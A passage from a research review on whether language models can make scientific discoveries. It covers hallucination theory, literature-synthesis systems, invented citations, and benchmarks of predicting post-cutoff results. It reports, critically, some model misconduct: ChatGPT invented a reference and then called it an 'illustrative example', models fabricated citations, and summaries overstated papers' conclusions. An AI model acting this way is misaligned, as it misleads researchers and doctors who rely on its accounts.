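The second ingredient is calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A calibrated language model, roughly speaking, produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text.

Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. Suppose half of such facts appear only once in the training data. Then about half of future posts will state facts the model has never seen, and a calibrated model will devote about half its output to unseen statements. But it cannot work out who ate what from other posts, and there are vastly more false lunches than true ones. Nearly all of its unseen statements will therefore be false. Leaving out some small terms, the rule is:

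false-statement rate ≥ monofact rate − calibration error

Kalai and Vempala's result covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. They see no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule. The result also does not cover titles of articles, which usually appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala add that further training can reduce false statements but worsen calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in simulations and found the relationship it predicts, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models and datasets.

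Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, gave something close to a mathematical version of the parrot argument. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model must innovate to make false statements, and one that innovates almost certainly makes them. More training data cannot remove the falsehoods while the model keeps innovating. A model could avoid them only by repeating its training data, which would prevent it from discovering anything.

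The argument against discovery depends on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Suppose a trillion statements remain unseen and a thousand of them are true. Each then has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, so however the model divides its output among them, only about one in a billion of the unseen statements it produces will be a discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove the general version and conclude that no learning method could make discoveries under these assumptions. This would also rule out discoveries by a human scientist with the same evidence, so the assumption must be wrong as a description of science.

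### A frontier of plausible statements

In science, unseen statements are not equally likely to be true. A chemist who had never come across potassium bromide would still expect one potassium atom to go with one bromine atom, and would think a formula with seven bromines very odd. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide all statements into three groups:

- Observed statements are in the training data.
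- Frontier statements are unseen, but the data makes them plausible without settling them.
- Arbitrary statements are unseen, and the data gives no reason to pick one over another.

Uzunoglu and colleagues define a discovery as a true statement from the frontier. They write α for the lowest chance that a frontier statement is true and β for the highest. They argue that scientists often reach a discovery through a plausible guess, which the evidence supports but does not prove. This answers the possible objection that discoveries are simply systematic facts, which follow from rules as arithmetic does.

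If a frontier statement has a 10% chance of being true, then ten such statements will contain, on average, one discovery and nine falsehoods. For statements with chance p of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is p/(1 − p). Every frontier statement has a chance between α and β, so the expected ratio for the model's whole frontier output must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

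If α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the expected number of falsehoods on the frontier is between 9 and 99 for every discovery. If both were 0.5, the expected number would be one falsehood per discovery. Asking safer questions, where most answers are nearly obvious, raises the chances, while more ambitious science lowers them and leads to more failures.

This range follows from simple arithmetic, and a person who guessed from the same frontier would face it too. With the figures above, somebody would have to check between 10 and 100 frontier statements per discovery. A proof checker can do that in an afternoon, but a hospital could not run 100 trials to find one treatment. The actual number of statements to check is higher, because a model also makes arbitrary statements. If half of its unseen output is arbitrary, and its frontier statements have a 10% chance of being true, then 100 unseen statements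 contain about 5 discoveries and 95 falsehoods, or 19 falsehoods for each discovery.

The theory also limits how much of a model's output can consist of discoveries:

share of discoveries ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

The limit depends on the monofact rate, which estimates how much of the subject the training data has missed. If every fact turned up many times, the data would cover nearly all of its source, leaving little to find. The limit also depends on β, the fraction of the most plausible guesses that are true. The sampling error shrinks as the number of documents grows. Calibration error raises the limit, because a badly calibrated model may put more of its output on the frontier than the data warrants.

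There is also a lower limit, which uses α in place of β and subtracts the errors instead of adding them. It falls as arbitrary statements make up more of the model's unseen output. With 10,000 documents, a monofact rate of 40%, a calibration error of 5%, α and β as before, and half of the unseen output arbitrary, discoveries make up between about 0.15% and 4.9% of the output at 95% confidence. Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that α and β are difficult to estimate in practice.

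The theory shares some limitations with the work it builds on. It describes a model that generates text without a prompt, whereas scientists give models particular problems to work on. It also defines a discovery as a statement that the same source could have produced later, which is close to what Wolf calls filling gaps. An idea that overturned the field would probably count as noise under this theory, because the training data would be evidence against it.

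### Experiments with materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues then tested whether training data with more monofacts leads to more discoveries. They used two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, whose training data ends in June and August 2024.

The materials science test used the Materials Project, a public database. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 copy. The model had to produce each test material's exact formula from its list of chemical elements, some target properties such as stability, and the positions of its atoms with their identities removed. A training example counted as a monofact if no other example had the same set of elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, would not be monofacts if both were in the training data, since both contain only hydrogen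 and oxygen.

They built training sets of 10,000 examples with monofact rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They then continued training on 4,000 more examples that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which had been given the correct answers.

For gpt-oss-20b, this is how often at least one of 16 attempts matched the real formula:

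| Model's input | No monofacts | 50% monofacts | All monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes atom positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Leaves them out | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain from the lowest to the highest rate is about 6.5 points in both rows, so the atom positions do not explain it. Most of the gain comes in the upper half of the range. Going from no monofacts to 50% adds only a little over one point, which is close to statistical noise.

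In the gene regulation task, the model had to name the single edit that would change the activity of a 200-letter stretch of DNA by given amounts in three kinds of human cell. Here a monofact was a stretch that shared no more than 150 letters with any other training example. Recovery again rose with the monofact rate for both models, whether they had one attempt or 16.

Training data with more monofacts is usually more varied, and that variety might have caused the rise in recovery. So the researchers made new training sets of 10,000 materials that always covered the same 5,000 sets of elements, and varied only how many of those sets appeared once. Recovery still rose as that number increased. Allowing the models more reasoning raised the scores without changing the trend.

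The trend disappeared when the models were trained on each example three or five times. Calibration error then grew with the monofact rate, and recovery stayed roughly flat, as the theory predicts. Monofacts from DNA did not help much with materials either. A model trained only on the DNA task did far worse at finding formulas, although adding DNA data to materials data helped slightly.

The main materials result fits the theory less well than the checks do. Kalai and Vempala's reasoning implies that a model trained on more monofacts should produce more unseen statements, both true and false. That happened on held-out materials from the 2024 copy of the database. On the newer materials, 98% to 99% of the output was already unseen at every monofact rate, and with more monofacts the model produced correct formulas in place of some false ones. This is a better result for discovery, but Uzunoglu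 and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem need not hold when the test data differs so much from the training data.

The experiments count only exact recovery of a known target as a discovery. That is too strict in one way, because a different formula might have met the same requirements and would still have scored zero. It is generous in other ways. Every test material was already in the database, so the models found materials that were new to them but known to people. The person setting the task knew that an answer existed and, in the main version, could supply the positions of its atoms, which nobody has for an undiscovered material. A success also meant only that one of 16 formulas was right, so a chemist would still have to find out which one in a laboratory.

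## How well models find and summarise existing research

Language models sometimes synthesise existing research very well. For example, they have found solutions in old papers to Erdős problems, mathematical questions that were still marked as open on a public list. But a system can find the right paper and still misreport what it showed or who wrote it. People who think models only synthesise the literature usually assume that they do it well.

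### How a retrieval system answers a question

A chatbot without search has to write references from whatever training left in its parameters, and it does this badly. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, fabricated 78% to 90% of its research citations, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). A retrieval system looks up papers first and gives the model their text to work from. It usually works in five steps:

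1. Search. A model turns the question into keyword queries, or software compares the question with stored passages by meaning. For the second method, the software has already turned every passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Select. Most of what a search returns is useless, so a second model scores the passages against the question and keeps the best.
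3. Write. The model receives the question and the chosen passages, and drafts an answer.
4. Cite. The model links each statement to the passage it came from.
5. Check. A model looks for gaps and unsupported statements in the draft, searches again and revises.

PaperQA2, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, selects evidence by having a model summarise each passage with the question in mind before anything goes into the answer. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, found that this step made answers significantly more accurate, but that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with it than without it.

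Some systems take the riskier approach of writing the text first and adding citations afterwards. *AI-Assisted Tools for Scientific Review Writing* (Silva, Gouveia and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finishes a paragraph, searches for references on the same subject and has a model insert some of them. The references are real, but they may not support the sentences they follow. Silva and colleagues judged the review drafts promising but too weak in critical analysis and originality for a top journal.

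*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that searching repeatedly, and following the reference lists of the papers found, turned up about ten times as large a share of the relevant papers as ordinary keyword search. A paper counted as relevant if the human authors had cited it, which is a doubtful standard. A language model acting as judge rated only 51% of the human authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers that the best automated rankers picked. However, the judge may favour the same kind of paper that other software favours.

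### Comparisons with experts

To test PaperQA2, experts wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. The people it was compared with had a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and were offered $3 to $12 per question as an incentive. PaperQA2 gave fewer wrong answers than they did, getting 85.2% of the questions it answered right, against their 73.8%. But it declined to answer about 22% of the questions, and over the whole set it got 66.0% right to their 67.7%, which is no real difference.

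Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 write 240 articles about human genes. Experts graded statements from these articles and from the matching Wikipedia pages without knowing the source of each. In PaperQA2's articles, 13.5% of the statements cited a source that did not support them, compared with 24.9% on Wikipedia. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so this is an easier comparison than review articles by specialists would have been.

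OpenScholar is the best-known later system. Akari Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, published it in *Nature* in February 2026. It searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 250 million passages, and a small model then writes the answer. For the main comparison, specialists wrote answers to 108 questions, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen scientists then compared these with the system's answers.

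Evaluators preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by experts 51% of the time. The figure rose to 70% when GPT-4o replaced OpenScholar's small model and the search system stayed the same. GPT-4o without the search system was preferred 32% of the time, so access to the right passages took it from clearly worse than an expert to clearly better.

Some of that advantage came from length. Answers from the two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts' answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), and the scientists liked the extra breadth and depth. Such a preference is weak evidence that the details are right. In another test, described in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one system's surveys scored 4.42 out of 5 for content, but a model that tried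 to answer specific questions about the topic using only those surveys scored 1.97 out of 10.

The University of Washington reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as the experts did, with no invented titles in its computer science and biomedical answers. A real reference may still be poor support for a statement, though. Asai (2024), in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, scores how fully and precisely citations support the statements they are attached to. On computer science questions, adding OpenScholar's search system to GPT-4o raised this score from 0.1 to 39.5 out of 100, but much of the support was still poor.

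Asai also lists the system's faults. It may cite a paper that mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it, and it sometimes cites from memory, which can produce an invented reference. It cannot read papers behind a paywall, so it is weaker in fields with few open-access papers. The team emphasises in the *Nature* paper that language models cannot fully automate literature synthesis, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026).

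Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, report that newer models had come close to full marks, or passed human scores, on parts of the older biology test that included PaperQA2's questions. Their new test removes the multiple-choice options and often makes the model find the paper, figure or table itself. Scores there were 26 to 46 percentage points lower, depending on the model and task, so the old scores had partly reflected how convenient the questions were.

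In *DeepER-Med* (2026), the newest comparison judged by experts, 11 specialists graded answers to 100 medical questions. The DeepER-Med system gave 77 highly accurate answers, and the best of three commercial systems, one of them OpenAI's Deep Research, gave 69. These are good results, but DeepER-Med's developers put together the questions.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A model may misstate a paper's conclusion even when it has the paper's text. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim: dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

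One of the papers reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people. Two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 model described the drug in its summary as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial result as stated does not justify that claim, which a doctor could act on.

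Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of the three kinds. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained many more:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Every model here except Claude did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may make them more likely, and that training on human ratings may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers.

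Three of the models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, also summarised 100 full medical articles for which experts had already written summaries in a journal for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect.

This strict measure counts a change from "was common" to "is common" as a broader claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence would have justified it. The table therefore overstates how often a summary would mislead readers. It is better evidence of a consistent tendency to broaden claims, which was mostly stronger in the newer models in this study.

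### Citations to papers that do not exist

Invented references now appear in published science. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections for titles that match no known work. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources. This failure rate was stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and counted only the rise above it.

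By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, which holds biology preprints, to 1.91% in SSRN, which holds social science working papers. Assuming the trend held to the end of the year, the estimate for 2025 is 146,932 invented references in these four collections alone. Most appeared one or two at a time in otherwise normal reference lists. In a set of bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

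The method cannot prove that a language model wrote any particular reference. But the rise came after ChatGPT's release, and it was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggests more use of AI.

A *Lancet* audit described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found a far lower rate, with 4,046 fabricated citations among 125.6 million references in biomedical papers, or about one in 31,000. Zhao and colleagues' figure for biomedical journals in August 2025 is 0.27%, or about one in 370. The *Lancet* figure covers several years, including early ones when the problem was small, and the audit looked for a narrower kind of error, invented titles whose identifiers led to unrelated papers. Both audits found a steep rise, but the true number is uncertain.

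Newer models invent fewer references, but they are still unreliable without search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web access. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were fabrications. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% were fabrications and 31.8% were correct in every detail. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, was correct in every detail 54.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated only 10.2% of its responses, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When models named a real paper but made a mistake, they usually got the first author right and made up the others.

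Web search reduces the number of invented references, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) still found them in the output of systems that could search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested open models from three Chinese developers offline and found that the 2026 versions cited far more than the 2025 versions, and so gave more fake references per answer. It suggests that the newer models learned to cite as a habit, possibly from training with search tools, and keep doing so when they cannot look anything up.

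### Has anyone studied this already?

Someone hoping to make a discovery most needs a literature tool to tell them whether a problem is still open. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested whether models can tell this, using 40 questions from papers accepted at a 2026 conference. The papers appeared after the models' training, and the searches excluded them, so the right answer was that nobody had studied the question.

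When Zyskind required a yes or no answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time. Usually it called the question open but described earlier papers as having already done most of the research needed to answer it. The other five leading systems had the same problem to a lesser degree. In 43 cases, an answer presented a cited paper as nearly settling the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

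The models could usually judge whether existing research had answered a question, but did not put that judgement in the answer a user would read. Across 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones judged better but also had a larger gap between judgement and answer. Zyskind could mostly close the gap by building the answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgement and paper checks, which raised how often Astra plainly said a question was unanswered from 8% to 95%. The models rarely made the opposite mistake of treating an answered question as unanswered. When a paper answering the question was available, they said so in 88% to 100% of cases.

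Overstating earlier work could discourage a researcher from pursuing a good problem. Zyskind tested this with AI models in place of human readers. The models almost never advised dropping a project, but after a hedged answer they were far more likely to advise explaining what was new about it.

### From a summary to a hypothesis

In *Machines like us scientists?* (2025), Blanche Schwappach, a cell biologist in Hamburg, describes putting three questions from her own field to ChatGPT and to SciSpace and Scopus AI, two tools that search scientific papers. This was one expert's informal trial with models from 2024 and early 2025, but it tested whether a tool notices that an accepted claim has little evidence behind it, which large benchmarks mostly don't test.

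The tools did well on the first two questions. They summarised a 50-year debate about how proteins move through the Golgi apparatus, a sorting station in the cell, though Schwappach still preferred the textbook. They also gathered scattered evidence that a protein called Get3 has two jobs, which the textbook does not make clear. ChatGPT cited an invented reference for this and, when challenged, called it an "illustrative example".

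The third question was which substance a protein called SLC33A1 carries across membranes. The accepted answer was acetyl-CoA, but Schwappach knew that only one experiment had tested this directly and that later papers had repeated the claim as fact without retesting it. None of the tools pointed this out, and none could propose another candidate when asked. In April 2025 a new study with purified protein confirmed the accepted answer. The tools had been correct, but they would have given the same answer if the claim had been false, because they relied on how often it appeared in papers.

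King argues that a trustworthy synthesis should separate direct observations from the authors' interpretations, and independently reproduced results from those of a single laboratory. Schwappach found that none of the tools could cleanly separate review articles from original research, which is an easier distinction. The tools would not have helped a scientist looking for a gap in the SLC33A1 literature, because the gap was in the evidence and their summaries reported only the conclusion.

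Such errors are a particular problem for hypotheses that join several findings, because the chance of an error grows with each link, as it does with each step an agent takes. In PaperQA2's gene articles, the citation supported the statement about 86% of the time. Swanson's fish oil proposal had two links. If two independent links were each sound at that rate, both would be sound about 74% of the time. Checking the original papers before running an experiment would catch most of these errors with little effort.

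Tests of how well models find and summarise research reward agreement with published work, so even a system that answered every question correctly would not have discovered anything by doing so. PaperQA2's search for contradictions came closest to finding something new. It compared the claims in 93 biology papers with the rest of the literature and reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, of which experts confirmed 70%. Some of these may have been previously unnoticed, but finding out which paper was right would take another experiment.

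## Tests of results that models could not have read

To test whether a model can go beyond published work, researchers ask it to predict the findings of studies that appeared after its knowledge cut-off. They give it the background or the research question, then compare its prediction with the paper.

An ordinary exam can't distinguish working something out from remembering it, because a model may have read the textbook, the exam itself and websites that discuss the exam. A model cannot have memorised a result that did not exist when its training ended, so if it predicts such results better than chance, it must be extrapolating from earlier findings. The comparison with people is also fairer, because an expert who hasn't read the new paper doesn't know the result either.

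### Choosing the true abstract

The best-known test of this kind is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Neuroscientists on the team took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". They left the background and methods unchanged and corrected any later sentence that would have revealed the change. The altered abstract had to be wrong about the brain but still make sense.

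The human test-takers, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and academic staff in neuroscience, saw both versions and picked the one they thought was real. For the models, the researchers used the probabilities a model assigned to each next word to measure how predictable each version was, and counted the more predictable version as the model's choice.

The 15 models averaged 81.4% and the 171 people averaged 63.4%. Random guessing would score 50%. The human average rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item were counted. If every test-taker either knew the answer or guessed, the models knew about 63% of the answers and the people about 27%.

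Small models, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as larger ones. Versions trained further to hold conversations did worse than those trained only to predict text. Both models and people were right more often when they were more confident. Different items were hard for models and for people, so combining their judgements might work better than using either alone.

When the models saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions of an abstract, they did much worse, so they were evidently using the background and methods to judge which result was likely. This is good evidence of inference, but some of the models' success may come from noticing which result suits the introduction. Scientists write the background after they know the result, and they tend to mention the facts that lead up to it. The human test-takers had the same clues, so this doesn't explain why they did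 worse than the models.

Choosing between two outcomes leaves out most of the work that precedes a result, because somebody has already thought of the question, designed the experiment and reduced the possible outcomes to two. The test also rewards models for expecting typical results. Luo and colleagues point out that a finding a model confidently predicted might look like a small advance, while one that contradicted the model might be a breakthrough. A scientist who trusted the model could decide not to run the study that would contradict it.

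### Open questions from new papers

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with open questions instead of a choice between two options. Its benchmark, DBench-Bio, gets new questions every month, because a fixed set goes out of date as soon as developers train a model on newer text. Software collects recent abstracts from leading journals in 12 areas of biology. A language model turns each abstract into one question and a short reference answer, then discards pairs that are unclear, off-topic or about a minor detail. This left 4,231 questions from December 2025 and 3,791 from January 2026.

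A model also marks the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 3 means that the answer contains some correct information but also serious errors or gaps. Three biologists marked a sample, and their marks agreed with the model's well enough for Yang and colleagues to rely on the model.

All eleven models scored low in both months. OpenAI's GPT-5 series did best in nearly every area, and mathematical and computational biology was the hardest area for all the models. Letting a model search earlier papers barely helped, probably because it had already learned most of what the search found. Having the same model work as an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching did help. The models that reasoned before answering scored more than 90% on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, so a lack of basic biology knowledge did not cause their low scores on new findings.

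One question was how brusatol, a plant compound, slows stomach cancer. According to the new paper, brusatol makes cells break down an enzyme called P4HA2, which reduces their lactate and ultimately switches off a gene they need to divide. The model's first suggestion was that brusatol suppresses NRF2, a protein that protects cells from damage and that biologists had already linked to the compound. Its next four suggestions were other common ways drugs fight cancer.

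Yang and colleagues conclude that current models are poor at deriving new knowledge, but their examples only partly support this. The brusatol answer did not match the paper, but a drug can work in several ways, and the paper did not rule out the model's suggestions. Another question was how melatonin reduces inflammation in astrocytes, a type of brain cell. The model correctly named two of the molecules in the reference answer, NF-kappaB and SIRT1, but Yang and colleagues still count the answer as a failure because the rest was textbook material. A low score can therefore mean that the model was wrong, or that it gave a reasonable answer other than the one the researchers investigated. The results are also for models from late 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

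### The next idea after two papers

In *GIANTS* (2026), He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues tested whether a model can predict a paper's idea from two earlier papers that the paper builds on. They collected 17,839 papers from fields including physics, economics and computer science. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each paper, picked two earlier papers whose ideas the paper combined, and explained the combination. The tested models received summaries of the two earlier papers and had to state an idea that built on both. Gemini 3 Pro scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how close it was to the real idea.

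He-Yueya and colleagues also trained their own model, GIANTS-4B, for this task. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had it write eight ideas for each pair of papers. A model judge scored how similar each idea was to the real one, and the training used those scores as the reward. All the training papers were about language processing and came out before July 2023, while the 7,504 test papers came out later and covered every field. The average scores were:

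| Model | All test papers | Papers whose two sources were not in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 4.75 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to copy the real ideas | 5.01 | 5.10 |
| GIANTS-4B | 5.97 | 6.11 |

On this scale, a score of 5 or 6 means that the idea partly overlaps with the real one but misses at least one core mechanism, and a strong match starts at 7. The large Gemini models did no better than a model small enough to run on a laptop. GIANTS-4B came closer to the real idea than any of them, but usually still missed it.

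GIANTS-4B may have learned something about how ideas combine. It may also have learned what the target statements look like, since Gemini models had written all of them in a similar style. Training on language processing raised scores in robotics and biology at least as much as in language processing, which fits either explanation. Two doctoral students in computer science compared 30 pairs of ideas from GIANTS-4B and the original Qwen model. Excluding ties, they judged GIANTS-4B's idea closer to the real one about 90% of the time, so human judges saw the improvement too.

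The July 2023 cutoff applies only to GIANTS-4B's extra training. Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so their original training data may include many of the test papers. The low scores suggest that the models did not remember much, but the test does not ensure that they had never read the results.

The task is also easier than making a discovery, because the models are given the two papers to combine. Swanson's achievement with fish oil lay largely in noticing that two groups of papers belonged together. In this test, Gemini found the two papers by reading the later paper that reported the discovery, which nobody can do for a discovery that has not happened yet. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test the combining step on its own.

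### Theories checked against later papers

Scientists may test some of a theory's predictions without having heard of the theory. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to check theories that a system called Theorizer had written about artificial intelligence and language processing.

Theorizer finds up to 100 papers on a topic, extracts the relevant results from each, and has GPT-4.1 write theories. A theory consists of one or more laws, each with the conditions under which it should hold and the evidence for it. GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off is June 2024, but Theorizer could also read papers up to June 2025. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write theories from memory. They asked for accurate theories in some runs and novel ones in others.

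They then tested the laws against papers from July to December 2025. For each law, another model wrote roughly five predictions and a strict rule for what would count as a test of each. For example, if a law implied that a technique improves machine translation, a paper had to report translation quality with and without the technique to count. The model judged whether each paper supported the prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

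| What the model aimed for | Source | Tested predictions that later papers supported | Laws that at least one later paper tested | Laws that described a new effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% | 69% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% | 36% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% | 99% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% | 90% |

The last column is based on a sample of 100 laws per row. "New" means only that the effect was missing from the roughly 70 papers the system had retrieved on the topic.

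The 90% success rate is the highest in the table but the least impressive, because only about a third of those laws described an effect that was missing from the retrieved papers. Laws that restate what researchers already see are likely to hold up in the next six months of papers too. The 61% for novel laws written from papers is more interesting, because reading the literature nearly doubled the share of such laws that held up, compared with writing from memory.

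That figure rests on only 121 laws, because later papers had not tested any predictions of the other novel laws. Scientists are also less likely to publish negative results, which makes contradictions harder to find, as Jansen and colleagues point out. GPT-4.1 was overconfident about the novel laws it wrote from papers, giving them a 76% chance of being true on average. It gave those it wrote from memory a 67% chance, about twice the share that later papers supported. A researcher who wants new ideas from such a system would have to test many of them, and could not use the model's confidence to decide which to test first.

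### How leaked answers inflate a score

All these results depend on the models not having seen the answers. Suppose that 30% of the questions in a test leaked into the training data. The model gets 95% of the leaked questions right and 60% of the others. Its total score is

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 28.5% + 42% = 70.5%

The leak makes the model appear to predict results with 70.5% accuracy when its real accuracy is 60%. On a test with two options, that would roughly double its apparent lead over guessing, from 10 points to 20.5. On BrainBench, it would put the model above the neuroscientists instead of below them.

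Preprints are the most obvious way for answers to leak into a model's training data, since biologists often post a paper online months before a journal publishes it. For BrainBench, Luo and colleagues compared items from early and late 2023, because leaked preprints would be expected to raise scores on the early items. They found no sign that models did better on those. DBench-Bio uses the date on which a paper entered the PubMed database instead of its official publication date, but a preprint can be older than either. A safer method would be to search for a preprint of every paper and drop any item whose preprint came out before the training cut-off.

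DBench-Bio is supposed to test each model only on papers published after its release, but three of its models came out between 11 and 23 December 2025, partway through the first month of questions. The January questions avoid this problem and gave similar results, so it probably didn't matter much.

Selecting papers by publication date does not exclude old knowledge, because a new paper can repeat it. One DBench-Bio question was about the main ways cancer cells themselves help a tumour escape the immune system. The reference answer includes the protein PD-L1, which cancer drugs have targeted for years. The question apparently came from a review article, and a model could answer most of it from memory however recent the article was.

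Questions can also contain hints. Asking how brusatol inhibits stomach cancer reveals that it does, which may have been the hardest thing to find out. The answer to a yes-or-no question based on a paper's main finding is usually yes, since journals prefer positive results. Researchers could check for such hints by removing the key details from a question and testing whether a model still beats chance.

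Another check for memorisation compares how well a model predicts a passage with how well ordinary software compresses it. If the model predicts it easily but the software compresses it poorly, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But for models whose training data is public, the measure gave similar values for papers that were in the data and papers that were not, so the check can't show whether a model has read a particular paper. Luo and colleagues take this result to mean that models store general patterns from papers they have seen once.

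The most convincing check on the BrainBench result was to train a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and every BrainBench abstract. The model still beat the human experts. This is the only one of these checks that removes the answers from the training data instead of looking for traces of them. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if it were living in an earlier year does not work reliably, especially when the later knowledge has only an indirect causal link to the question.

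### The 1911 test

The strictest test trains a model only on text from before a chosen year and asks it to make a discovery that people made later. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities.

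A model trained on physics journals up to 1911 would already have seen the first steps towards general relativity. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Asking the model for a better theory of gravity would also give it the problem to solve, and Wolf considers finding the problem the harder part. Success would still be extraordinary, because the model would have to work out that mass curves space and time and find the equations that describe how.

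In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), also at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect models to fail the 1911 test. Zahavy argues that language models are very good at finding patterns in data and are quickly getting good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing new explanations. The main example is general relativity, because Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory. Searching only for the shortest description of the observations would have given little reason to change the existing picture of space. A model that passed the test would refute this argument, at least for that kind of model.

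### Models with old cut-offs

Several groups trained models on historical text in 2025 and 2026, but few aimed to test whether the models could make discoveries. A team of economic historians made the Ranke-4B models, trained on text up to cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model for studying how cut-offs work. The largest model described in detail is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026).

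Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one called TypewriterLM and gave it and several others the same school science questions. These mostly have four options, so guessing gets about 25%:

| Model | Dates of training text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 | 33.9% | 22.9% |
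| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
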